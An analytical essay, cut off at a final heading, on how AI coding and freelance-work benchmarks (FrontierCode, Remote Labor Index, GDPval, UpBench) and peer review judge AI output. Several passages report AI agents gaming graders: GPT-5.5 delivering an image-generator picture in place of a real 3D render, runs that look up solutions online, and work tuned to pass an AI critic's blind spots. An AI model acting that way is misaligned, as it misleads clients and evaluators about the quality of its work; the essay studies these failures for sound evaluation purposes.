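Some unfair tests seem to have remained after the inspection. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 60 Django patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones. They judged eight to be correct, mostly because the failing test checked something the issue had not specified, such as the name of a helper function. They had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the other 52 by whether the issue required the tested behavior. The result was yes for six, no for 32 and unclear for 14.

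That is one model's opinion, and no person checked it. But if it is roughly right, many of these patches are wrong only by a standard that wasn't in the issue. Before anyone can write a fair test, somebody has to decide what the task includes, which can be hard. The PostgreSQL issue, for example, was a request for a new way of passing the password, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that includes handling a password stored as a number.

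### Maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode

FrontierCode is a benchmark in which maintainers make acceptance decisions in advance. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, launched it on 8 June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers built the tasks from projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task.

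The task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. The agent also gets the project's general rules for testing and style, but has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. Each task has a rubric with two kinds of criteria. Blockers are faults that would make the maintainer reject the change, such as wrong behavior or edits outside the permitted files. Non-blockers, such as readability, only affect the score.

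If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 when the patch meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score works roughly like this:

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ.

A patch with clumsy names might therefore score 85%, while an elegant patch that fails one blocker scores zero. Cognition also calculates a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker. The pass rate is closer to an acceptance rate, but the headline figures are scores, which can't exceed the pass rate.

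The rubrics combine six methods of grading:

| Method | What happens | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | The grader adds hidden tests to the project and runs them | All the tests pass |
| Command | The grader runs the project's build, style checks or existing tests | The command finishes without an error |
| Reverse-classical | The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code | The tests fail |
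| Adaptive classical | A language model adapts the hidden tests, or the program, to fit the agent's solution | The adapted tests pass |
| Scope | The grader checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a language model | The change stays within the limits |
| Prompt | An LLM judge reviews the change against a written instruction | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

The adaptive method deals with the strict tests that OpenAI complained about. If an agent gives a function an unexpected name, the language model can change the name in the test and then run the test as usual. The risk is that the model also changes the test to accept a real mistake.

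The reverse method catches tests that already pass on the old code, a common fault in the speed fixes that Qi and colleagues examined. But the method's requirement is fairly easy to meet. A test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code because the function isn't there, however little the test checks.

Cognition checked the rubrics in several rounds. Each task's author tried to get a bad solution accepted, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see if the rubric wrongly rejected it. Devin also looked for ways to cheat. The author then wrote four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, and an experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed the result.

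### The LOG_WARNING task

One published example comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent must write a function called LOG_WARNING that prints warnings to standard error, the output channel for error messages, and then use it for every warning in the code. The function must add the prefix "warning:" automatically and print even when the user has not asked for detailed output.

When a warning runs over several lines, the maintainer wants one call to LOG_WARNING with all the lines chained onto it. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used LOG_WARNING for the first line and sent the remaining lines straight to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the output could distinguish the two versions. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the chained warnings will go there whole, while Opus's will be split between the file and standard error.

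The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus's patch scores zero. The objection is sound, and it resembles the complaints about code quality in METR's study. In an ordinary review, however, resolving it would probably take one comment and a few minutes' work. A zero on this task means that the patch is not ready to merge, but it can still be useful.

The task is also close to the line between requiring a fair inference and omitting an instruction. The prompt asks the agent to "encapsulate all warning logs" in the new function. A careful programmer could infer that the later lines belong there too, but the prompt does not say so outright. OpenAI counted a SWE-Bench Pro task as broken if its tests enforced requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, whereas FrontierCode is meant to test inference. FrontierCode's fairness therefore depends on how well maintainers, who know their project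 intimately, judge what an outsider could infer about it.

### Scores and versions

Cognition ran each model five times per task at every available level of reasoning effort and reported the score from its best level. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led on the hardest 50 tasks (Diamond) with 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Opus scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks (Main) and 51.8% on all 150 (Extended).

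Because the subsets are nested, these averages also imply scores for the easier tasks. The figures below for the middle and easiest tasks are approximate because a model's best effort level may differ between subsets. Kimi K2.6 was the best open model at launch.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 50 (reported) | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Middle 50 (implied) | 55% | 28% |
| Easiest 50 (implied) | 87% | 79% |

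The much-quoted 13.4% describes the hardest third of the benchmark. On the easiest third, both models met most of the maintainers' standards in June 2026. Lu and colleagues do not explain how they ranked difficulty. If they used the models' own results, the Diamond scores are low partly because the tasks were chosen for being ones the models did badly on.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. Version 1.1 gives a score of zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, for example by looking up the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, compares eight models, each at its best level of effort, on the two revised versions.

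| Model | Version 1.1 (Main) | Version 2.0 | Rank on version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 1st |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 2nd |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 6th |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 3rd |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 4th |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 5th |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 8th |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 7th |

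Scores from different versions are not comparable. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers than version 1.1, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The extra blockers alone can lower scores a lot. A model that independently clears each blocker 95% of the time would pass 60% of tasks with ten blockers but only 49% of tasks with 14. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the original Main tasks and Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1, but that rise reflects a changed test as well as a better model.

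Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should find and fix both. This is in tension with the scope criteria, which penalise changes that go beyond the task. Real maintainers also demand both, and contributors sometimes misjudge which applies.

### Whether the rubric predicts a merge

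Lu and colleagues write that "any PR that satisfies these standards would actually be approved". To test this, maintainers would need to review new patches that nobody had seen when the rubrics were written, without knowing the scores. The researchers would then count how many passing patches the maintainers rejected and how many failing ones they approved. Ideally, some reviewers would be maintainers of the same project who had not helped write the rubric.

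The launch post reports no such check. The closest step it describes is calibration, in which the same person writes both the rubric and the four solutions used to test it. Calibration can confirm that the rubric matches its author's opinion of those solutions, but it can't reveal much about faults the author never thought of. A patch with a fault that the rubric doesn't list can still get full marks.

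The launch post also gives no score for human contributors, whereas METR used golden patches as its baseline. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a competent newcomer to one of these projects would score 50% or 90% on the Main tasks.

FrontierCode's standard has also moved away from what the projects accepted in practice. Cognition reports that the reference solution differs from the merged pull request in 80% of version 2.0 tasks, up from 60% in the original version. Checking often turned up subtle faults in the merged code, and in one case an AI agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. Correcting such faults probably makes the benchmark a better measure of good code. But maintainers merged the originals, and some of those would presumably fail the rubric today. FrontierCode therefore measures what a maintainer would want after 40 hours of thought, which may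 be stricter than what the same maintainer would accept in an ordinary review.

Cognition's main figure for the benchmark's accuracy is hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues first describe it as an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro. Later in the same post, they describe it as 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks", and misclassifications would also include correct solutions that fail. If a benchmark wrongly passes 20 of every 100 solutions and wrongly fails ten, cutting only the false positives by 81% reduces total errors from 30 to about 14, or by 54%. The post attributes the figure to an analysis of agents' attempts but doesn't explain who decided which solutions were correct.

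Outsiders can't easily settle these questions. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, a sensible precaution after SWE-bench Verified's tasks did. Cognition offers to evaluate other companies' models, and Epoch AI takes the scores it publishes from Cognition's leaderboard.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. In September, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the company's new coding model by citing its 50.0% score on version 1.1, which was within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. Seven weeks later, version 2.0 moved SWE-2 from third to sixth among the eight models in Cognition's comparison. Cognition published that drop, which suggests that it was not rigging the benchmark for its own model.

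The scores give little evidence that the drop came from Cognition tuning SWE-2 to the older tasks. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0. The benefit of the extra training therefore carried over to the new tasks.

### AI reviewers and patches that only look right

FrontierCode uses an LLM to judge code quality, and some software teams now have an AI reviewer check every change before merging it. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested how well such reviewers catch patches that pass a benchmark's tests but are wrong. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose coding tool relies on such a reviewer.

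Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed the same 90 Django patches at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The reviewers could read the issue and the code, run commands and write their own tests. They had no internet access and could not see the golden patch or the tests that determined the right answer. After rechecking, the researchers counted 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct.

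| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2, 2, 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2, 3, 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2, 7, 4 of 35 |

Every reviewer accepted bad work far more often than it rejected good work. About 17% of Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, a review by Opus at medium effort would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91% and cost about nine cents a patch.

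Researchers could in principle correct for a reviewer's errors with the formula used earlier for METR's maintainers, p = (A − f)/(s − f). For Opus at medium effort, s is 94% and f is 47%, so the formula divides by 0.47, and every point of error in the measured acceptance rate becomes about two points of error in the estimated share of good patches. The values of s and f also come from a small set of Django patches and could be quite different elsewhere.

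Some of the accepted patches may have been fine, since the group counted as wrong includes the 32 patches whose issues may not have required the tested behavior. Opus at high effort accepted eight of the other 23, or 35%. It accepted one of the six patches that clearly broke a requirement in the issue.

Familiarity with the benchmark seemed to make Opus a worse judge. Given only the text of an issue, it could often reproduce the official fix from memory. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it could reproduce completely, compared with 27% where it could reproduce only part of the fix. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix. Or the issues with memorized fixes may have been harder to review.

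Of 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. These reviewers either misjudged whether the defect mattered or reasonably decided that it didn't need a fix. In a FrontierCode rubric, the maintainer has already named the defect and marked whether it is a blocker. An LLM judge that only has to look for a named defect has an easier job than the reviewers had, so its error rate is probably lower than theirs. But Shen and colleagues told their reviewers not to reject a patch over style, so their results don't include an error rate for the judgments of readability and design that FrontierCode leaves to a model.

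## The Remote Labor Index and the standard of a paying client

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) judges AI agents' work by whether a reasonable client would accept it, because an advertisement or a ring design can't be tested by running it, as code can. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, gave the same projects to agents, and had people judge the results by that standard.

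### Projects and scoring

The team from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought most of the projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The freelancers sold samples of their past work for an average of $41. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished deliverable. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the agent must turn a voice recording into a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

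The Remote Labor Index excludes jobs that require talking with the client, working in a team, or waiting to judge the result, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes content writing, because AI could already do many of those jobs. The headline score, the automation rate, is therefore not the share of all remote work that agents can do, and excluding jobs that AI does well lowers it.

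Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's, knowing which is which. They give it a 1 if it falls short of the professional's work and a reasonable client would not accept it, a 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and a client would accept it, and a 3 if it is better than the professional's. The majority decides the score. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. An evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average. Evaluators stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, and they forgive a minor omission if the professional's version has similar ones.

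Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first, but found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially in design. They therefore chose an overall judgment instead of written criteria like FrontierCode's.

The scale has no score for work that is worse than the professional's but still good enough to accept. Such work could be common, because clients care about price. Agents in the first round cost an average of $2.34 per project, and a small business might take a slightly duller logo at that price instead of paying $200 for a better one. The evaluators may be stricter than a real client in this respect.

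### Evaluators and real clients

The RLI evaluators are not the clients, so their acceptance decisions are hypothetical. They are also further from the real decision than METR's maintainers, who judged code for projects they look after, whereas RLI evaluators have to imagine how a stranger would react. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that little is known about how evaluators are helped to think like a customer with money at stake instead of judging by appearances.

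A real client can also ask for changes, and freelancers can ask what the client meant, show a draft and revise it. Some of the professionals' deliverables probably improved that way. The agents' instructions include "Do not ask any questions", and nobody outside the system comments on their work before the evaluators judge it.

No money changes hands in the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Its "dollars earned" figure is the sum of what the professionals charged for the projects an agent completed. Manus, the best agent in the first round, "earned" $1,720 of a possible $143,991. The evaluators therefore lack the reason to look closely that a client has before paying, and the reason to settle that a client has after paying a deposit.

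Clients also judge work by taste, and someone ordering an engagement ring may dislike a design for reasons that no brief would mention. Telling evaluators to imagine a reasonable client removes much of this variation in taste, which should make the scores more consistent. But it also means the RLI can't measure how often an agent would please the particular person who ordered the work.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

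The best score on the RLI was 2.5% at its release in October 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, at 15.8%. The rates below come from the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, as of late July 2026. Each rate corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0 (best at release) | 2.5% | 6 |
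| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Early reports, including Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, which differs from the leaderboard score by less than one project. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but a standard calculation puts them at about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and 1% to 5% for Manus, so chance in the choice of projects can't explain the rise from Manus to Fable 5.

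More resources and a new review step may explain part of it. In the first round, the team's own desktop setup gave agents one hour by default, and no project could cost more than $30. The 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a graphics processor when a job needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent now criticises each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the second accepts it or the budget runs out.

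The setup affects how many projects a model completes. In 2025, GPT-5 completed two with one setup and four with another. But the RLI team told Brand and Burnham that it had already added software and extended the time limit before testing Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine. The Center for AI Safety has not reported rerunning any older model under the full 2026 conditions, so its results can't separate the effect of better models from that of better setups. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is cleaner because both ran in the coding tool Claude Code with the same additions.

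Fable 5's budget cap of $150 is three-quarters of what people charge for the median project, and the client would still have to check the result.

### An automated judge that accepted too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both deliverables in real programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned it on work by four earlier agents (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max), adjusting a single threshold until the judge accepted about as much of this work as people had, which was 3.3%. They then ran it on two newer models.

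| Agents | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 15. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15, the other 28 (65%) were false acceptances by the human standard. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the judge's 45 acceptances were false by the same standard.

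The correction for reviewer error used with METR's maintainers would not have helped, because the judge's false acceptance rate, f, rose between the earlier agents and the newer models. The judge accepted only about 3% of the earlier agents' work, so f can't have been much above 3%. On the newer models' work, f was at least 11%. Correcting GPT-5.5's score with an estimate of f from the earlier agents would have given at least 15%, more than twice the human figure.

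The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. This makes it useful for checking whether a new model is better than an old one, though the post names only six agents, a small sample for a correlation. The judge was less reliable on the size of the gaps between agents. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 2.1 points when people scored the work and by 0.9 when the judge did.

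One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted a measured floor plan of an apartment and photorealistic pictures of its redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and make the pictures from that. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen model without surface textures, along with an attractive picture made with an image generator. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes. According to the Center for AI Safety, current agents are weakest at operating this kind of software, so an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the AI workers it is judging.

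That explanation is plausible, but the post doesn't give a count of the judge's errors of this kind. The new working method may also have contributed. The newer models revised their work until an AI critic approved it, which favours work that AI reviewers rate highly, even if it has faults they can't detect. If the judge missed the same faults as the critic, it would overrate this work in particular.

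A real client might have missed the fake too. A homeowner without 3D software could approve the picture, pay, and only later learn from the builder that the room can't look like that. That approval would be a real acceptance decision, but it would be worse evidence about the design than a trained evaluator's hypothetical verdict.

### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a deliverable was acceptable. Agreement this high is easy to reach when nearly every deliverable is bad. Two people who each independently accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would both reject 95.06% and both accept 0.06%, so they would agree on 95.1%.

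Statisticians deal with this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each evaluator accepts a fraction *a* of the work, chance agreement is *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

The 94.4% figure doesn't show that the evaluators were guessing, however, because the best agent's 2.5% is a majority-vote score, and individual evaluators may have accepted more. If the 94.4% refers to yes-or-no decisions by pairs of evaluators, they must have. Two people who each accept 2.5% of projects can disagree on at most 5%, and these evaluators disagreed on 5.6%, so they must have accepted at least 2.8% on average. Depending on how far above 2.8% their acceptance rate was, 94.4% agreement could be close to what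 guessing would produce or well above it.

| Share each evaluator accepts | Chance agreement | Kappa at 94.4% agreement | Chance that a second evaluator accepts what the first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 94.6% | −0.03 | 0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 | 72% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 0.83 | 86% |

Mazeika and colleagues don't give the acceptance rate needed to identify the right row. They report revising the instructions and checking the evaluators' work until agreement reached at least 85% "on a random subset of the projects", and agreement of 94.4% with the final instructions. They don't say how large the sample was or which agents' work it included. If they kept measuring agreement on the projects they were using to improve the instructions, the final figure would also be somewhat inflated. The evaluators could therefore have agreed well about what to accept, or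 hardly at all, and still have produced the 94.4%.

Other evidence suggests that most of the 2025 rejections were sound, because many deliverables had flaws that people could agree on without sharing a fine sense of quality. Among the deliverables whose problems the team classified, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

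The team also checked every acceptance by hand, which protects the score against false acceptances. To look for false rejections, two of the researchers re-evaluated 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no mistakes. With 95% confidence, up to 5.8% of rejections could still be wrong. For Manus, that would be about 14 good deliverables rejected, compared with six accepted, so evaluators could have turned down as much as 70% of the good work without the researchers finding a mistake in their sample.

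Agreement between evaluators will become more informative as agents improve. If two people each accepted 15.8% of projects at random, they would agree only 73% of the time, so 94% agreement would be well above chance. But Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as obvious failures give way to borderline cases. For example, the Center for AI Safety criticises Fable 5's ring for its rounded, low-effort prongs, which is a finer judgment than whether a file opens. The Center's 2026 results don't include a new agreement figure.

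### Blind comparison in GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also compares AI work with a professional's, but the graders aren't told which is which. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations and include preparing a price quote or a profit-and-loss report. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For the 220 public tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank the deliverables, which takes over an hour per comparison.

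Hiding whether a person or an AI did the work guards against prejudice, which is why Repairnator's creators invented a human engineer to submit their bot's patches. RLI does not hide this from its evaluators. GDPval does, but experts may still recognise a model from its output. OpenAI's models used many dashes, for example, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

In GDPval's original results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated at least as good as the professional's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham, while the top RLI score was 4%. Differences between the tasks explain much of that gap. GDPval mostly involves research, writing and office documents, whereas RLI projects are mostly multimedia work and take people four times as long on average. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* contrasts the high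 GDPval scores with AI's still muted economic effects, though slow adoption could explain that contrast even if the scores are accurate.

Losing a GDPval comparison doesn't make a deliverable unacceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If these ratings are typical of its losses, at most 18% of all its deliverables were unfit to use. Its score would then rise from 39% to over 80% if its work only had to be usable, rather than better than a professional's.

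GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the RLI's evaluators, but wins and losses were far more evenly balanced in GDPval. If each is about equally likely and ties are rare, chance agreement is around 50%, which makes the experts' kappa about 0.4. That is modest, but clearer evidence of shared judgment than the RLI figure. When RLI evaluators compared two agents' deliverables with each other, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, for a similar kappa of about 0.36.

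GDPval also has an automated grader, which agrees with experts 66% of the time, five points below the rate at which experts agree with each other. Agreement on single comparisons doesn't show whether the grader's errors cancel out. If they do, a model's overall score can still be nearly right, but errors that mostly favour the AI will inflate it, as the RLI judge's did. OpenAI says that its grader is not a full substitute for experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study of AI's energy use, relied on a language model to judge GDPval tasks and reports that it matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

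### Acceptance by a hypothetical manager

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) reports more than 60,000 ratings of answers by 41 language models to tasks based on a US government list of what people do in their jobs. Workers with experience of the task rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it, with no professional's deliverable for comparison. A score of 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better.

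Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The threshold of 8 is closest to the standard in the RLI and GDPval, although the workers had to remember or imagine an average worker's answer instead of seeing one.

| Study | Who judges | What they compare | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Three trained evaluators | AI work and a professional's, labelled | As good as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
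| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | AI work and a professional's, unlabelled | Rated as good as the professional's, or better |
| MIT | Workers with experience of the task | AI answer alone | A manager would use it without edits |

The MIT tasks were also easier to hand to a language model. GPT-4 first screened out those where AI seemed unlikely to cut the time needed by at least 10%. The prompts contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Most tasks supposedly take people between one and ten hours, but much of that time must normally go into finding information and dealing with other people, which the models didn't have to do. A short text can also look fine to a rater who never has to act on it. A manager who sent it to a customer might discover a mistake that the rater had no reason to look for.

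When tasks took ten times as long, the chance of a 7 or better fell by only about 6.6 percentage points. The slope in the data behind METR's time horizons is four times as steep. On the RLI, success doesn't fall with task length at all, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to report time horizons. Agents still struggle with some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a professional a long time.

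Unreliable ratings could also flatten the MIT slope. Any fall in the true success rate shows up in the ratings multiplied by s − f, where s is the rate at which raters accept good answers and f is the rate at which they accept bad ones. Noise could explain the whole difference from METR's slope only if s − f were about a quarter, which would mean that raters could barely tell good answers from bad, so noise is probably only part of the explanation. Mertens and colleagues put more weight on the difference in the kind of work, since METR's tasks are mostly programming and research problems with definite answers.

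### Paid jobs on Upwork

Upwork built *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) from 322 simple, fixed-price jobs with verified payments, including translation, data entry, engineering and writing. Clients paid the people who originally did the work. To evaluate AI agents on the same jobs, Upwork hired successful freelancers to write 5 to 20 criteria for each job and grade the agents' work against them. A job counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion marked critical or important.

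These graders were further removed from the client than the label "real jobs" suggests. They did not see the original deliverables or the messages between client and freelancer. Under their instructions, they could not use criteria such as "work is of professional quality", which were considered too subjective, and had to ignore quality beyond the listed requirements. Mazeika and colleagues rejected this approach for the RLI. In the published procedure, the agent also receives the rubric with the job, while a freelancer has to work out from the post what the client will care about. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics leave out taste, polish, communication and revision, all of which affect whether clients accept work. They did not measure how often two graders would agree.

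UpBench includes one round of revision, which the other three studies lack. When an agent failed, it received the grader's comments and tried again.

| Agent | Complete at the first attempt | Complete after one round of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

One round of comments added 11 to 14 points, and about a fifth of the failed jobs that got a second try then succeeded. Some of those might have succeeded on a second try without comments, but Yi and colleagues did not test this. If most of the gain comes from the comments, a single attempt understates how often an agent could satisfy a client who is willing to explain what is wrong. Explaining would take more of the client's time, though, and a paying client may give up after the first bad draft. UpBench can't show how often clients would give up, because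 the original clients never saw the AI's work.

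## Peer review of papers written by AI

Unlike UpBench's graders, journal editors and conference committees have made real decisions about papers that AI systems wrote or helped to write. But few of these decisions are public, and in experiments with ordinary submissions, two competent committees often disagreed about the same paper.

### How editors and committees decide

At a journal, an editor decides whether a submission is worth reviewing, then sends it to a few researchers in the field and makes a decision after reading their reports. Machine learning relies more on conferences, where a committee of volunteers handles thousands of papers in a few months. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) ran the 2021 edition of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and describe its review process in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Nearly every paper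 got at least three reviewers, who scored it from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it. Its authors replied, the reviewers discussed it, and an area chair recommended a decision. Senior area chairs helped keep standards even and settle borderline cases. The conference accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions, or 25.6%.

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reproduces the NeurIPS 2014 reviewer instructions, which list four criteria: technical soundness, clarity, originality and significance. A program can check parts of this by rerunning the code, verifying a proof written in a formal language, and looking up whether the cited works exist. But a research paper has no equivalent of SWE-bench's hidden tests, because no program can fully check whether an experiment tests what the paper claims, or whether anyone will find the result useful, which may take years to become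 clear.

Reviewers also miss errors that software could catch. ACL (2026), a leading conference on language processing, found more than 100 papers citing non-existent work among those it had accepted. Software flagged suspicious references and people confirmed them. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found a similar number among papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, another conference in the field.

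Whether a paper is accepted also depends partly on what else is submitted. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) shows that some AI conferences accept almost the same share of submissions every year. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and accepts 25% of them. If 20,000 weak papers were added and the rate stayed at 25%, it would accept 7,500, enough for three-quarters of the original 10,000. Submissions to NeurIPS more than tripled from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026). An acceptance in 2026 may therefore not mean the same as one in 2020.

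### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

The best-documented test of an AI system in peer review comes from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its university partners. Their system, The AI Scientist, uses language models to come up with a research idea, write and run the experiments, and write the paper. In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative and unexpected results in deep learning at ICLR, another of the main machine-learning conferences. Workshops are less selective than the conferences that host them. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

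People chose which papers to submit but did not edit them. According to the team's technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the system produced about 40 ideas in two batches. The team picked three, ran the whole process several times for each, and submitted the best manuscript on each idea. The report compares this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for peer review.

The workshop received 43 submissions. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that reviewers knew three of them might be AI-generated, but not which three, and could decline to review such papers. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in about the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not reach the threshold.

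The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful paper before publication, and withdrew this one after reviewers had scored it. The organisers therefore never did their own final review, which could still have led to a rejection, although they told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper.

### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper reports a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining familiar parts in new ways. The method adds a penalty during training that discourages large changes from one step of a sequence to the next. When the team checked the paper and its code, it found several errors:

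- The training and test data overlapped by about 57%.
- One caption misread a graph of the network's errors, and another figure contradicted the text by showing a rival design doing clearly better.
- The paper credited a standard type of network to a 2016 textbook instead of to its inventors, who published it in 1997.
- The description of the penalty was misleading. A reader could think that it applied to the network's internal memory, when it applied to the numbers representing each input.

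The overlap matters because the paper is about how well networks handle new problems. If a network can answer many of the test questions from memory, the test may miss a real benefit of the penalty. The reviewers could hardly have found the overlap by reading the paper, since the team found it in the code.

However, the paper's description of the penalty seems to have misled the reviewers. One of the two published reviews describes the penalty as acting on the network's internal memory, and the technical report's summary of all three reviews repeats this. The reviewers apparently recommended the paper without correctly understanding its method. The team still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline acceptance for a workshop, but judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

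### One acceptance in three

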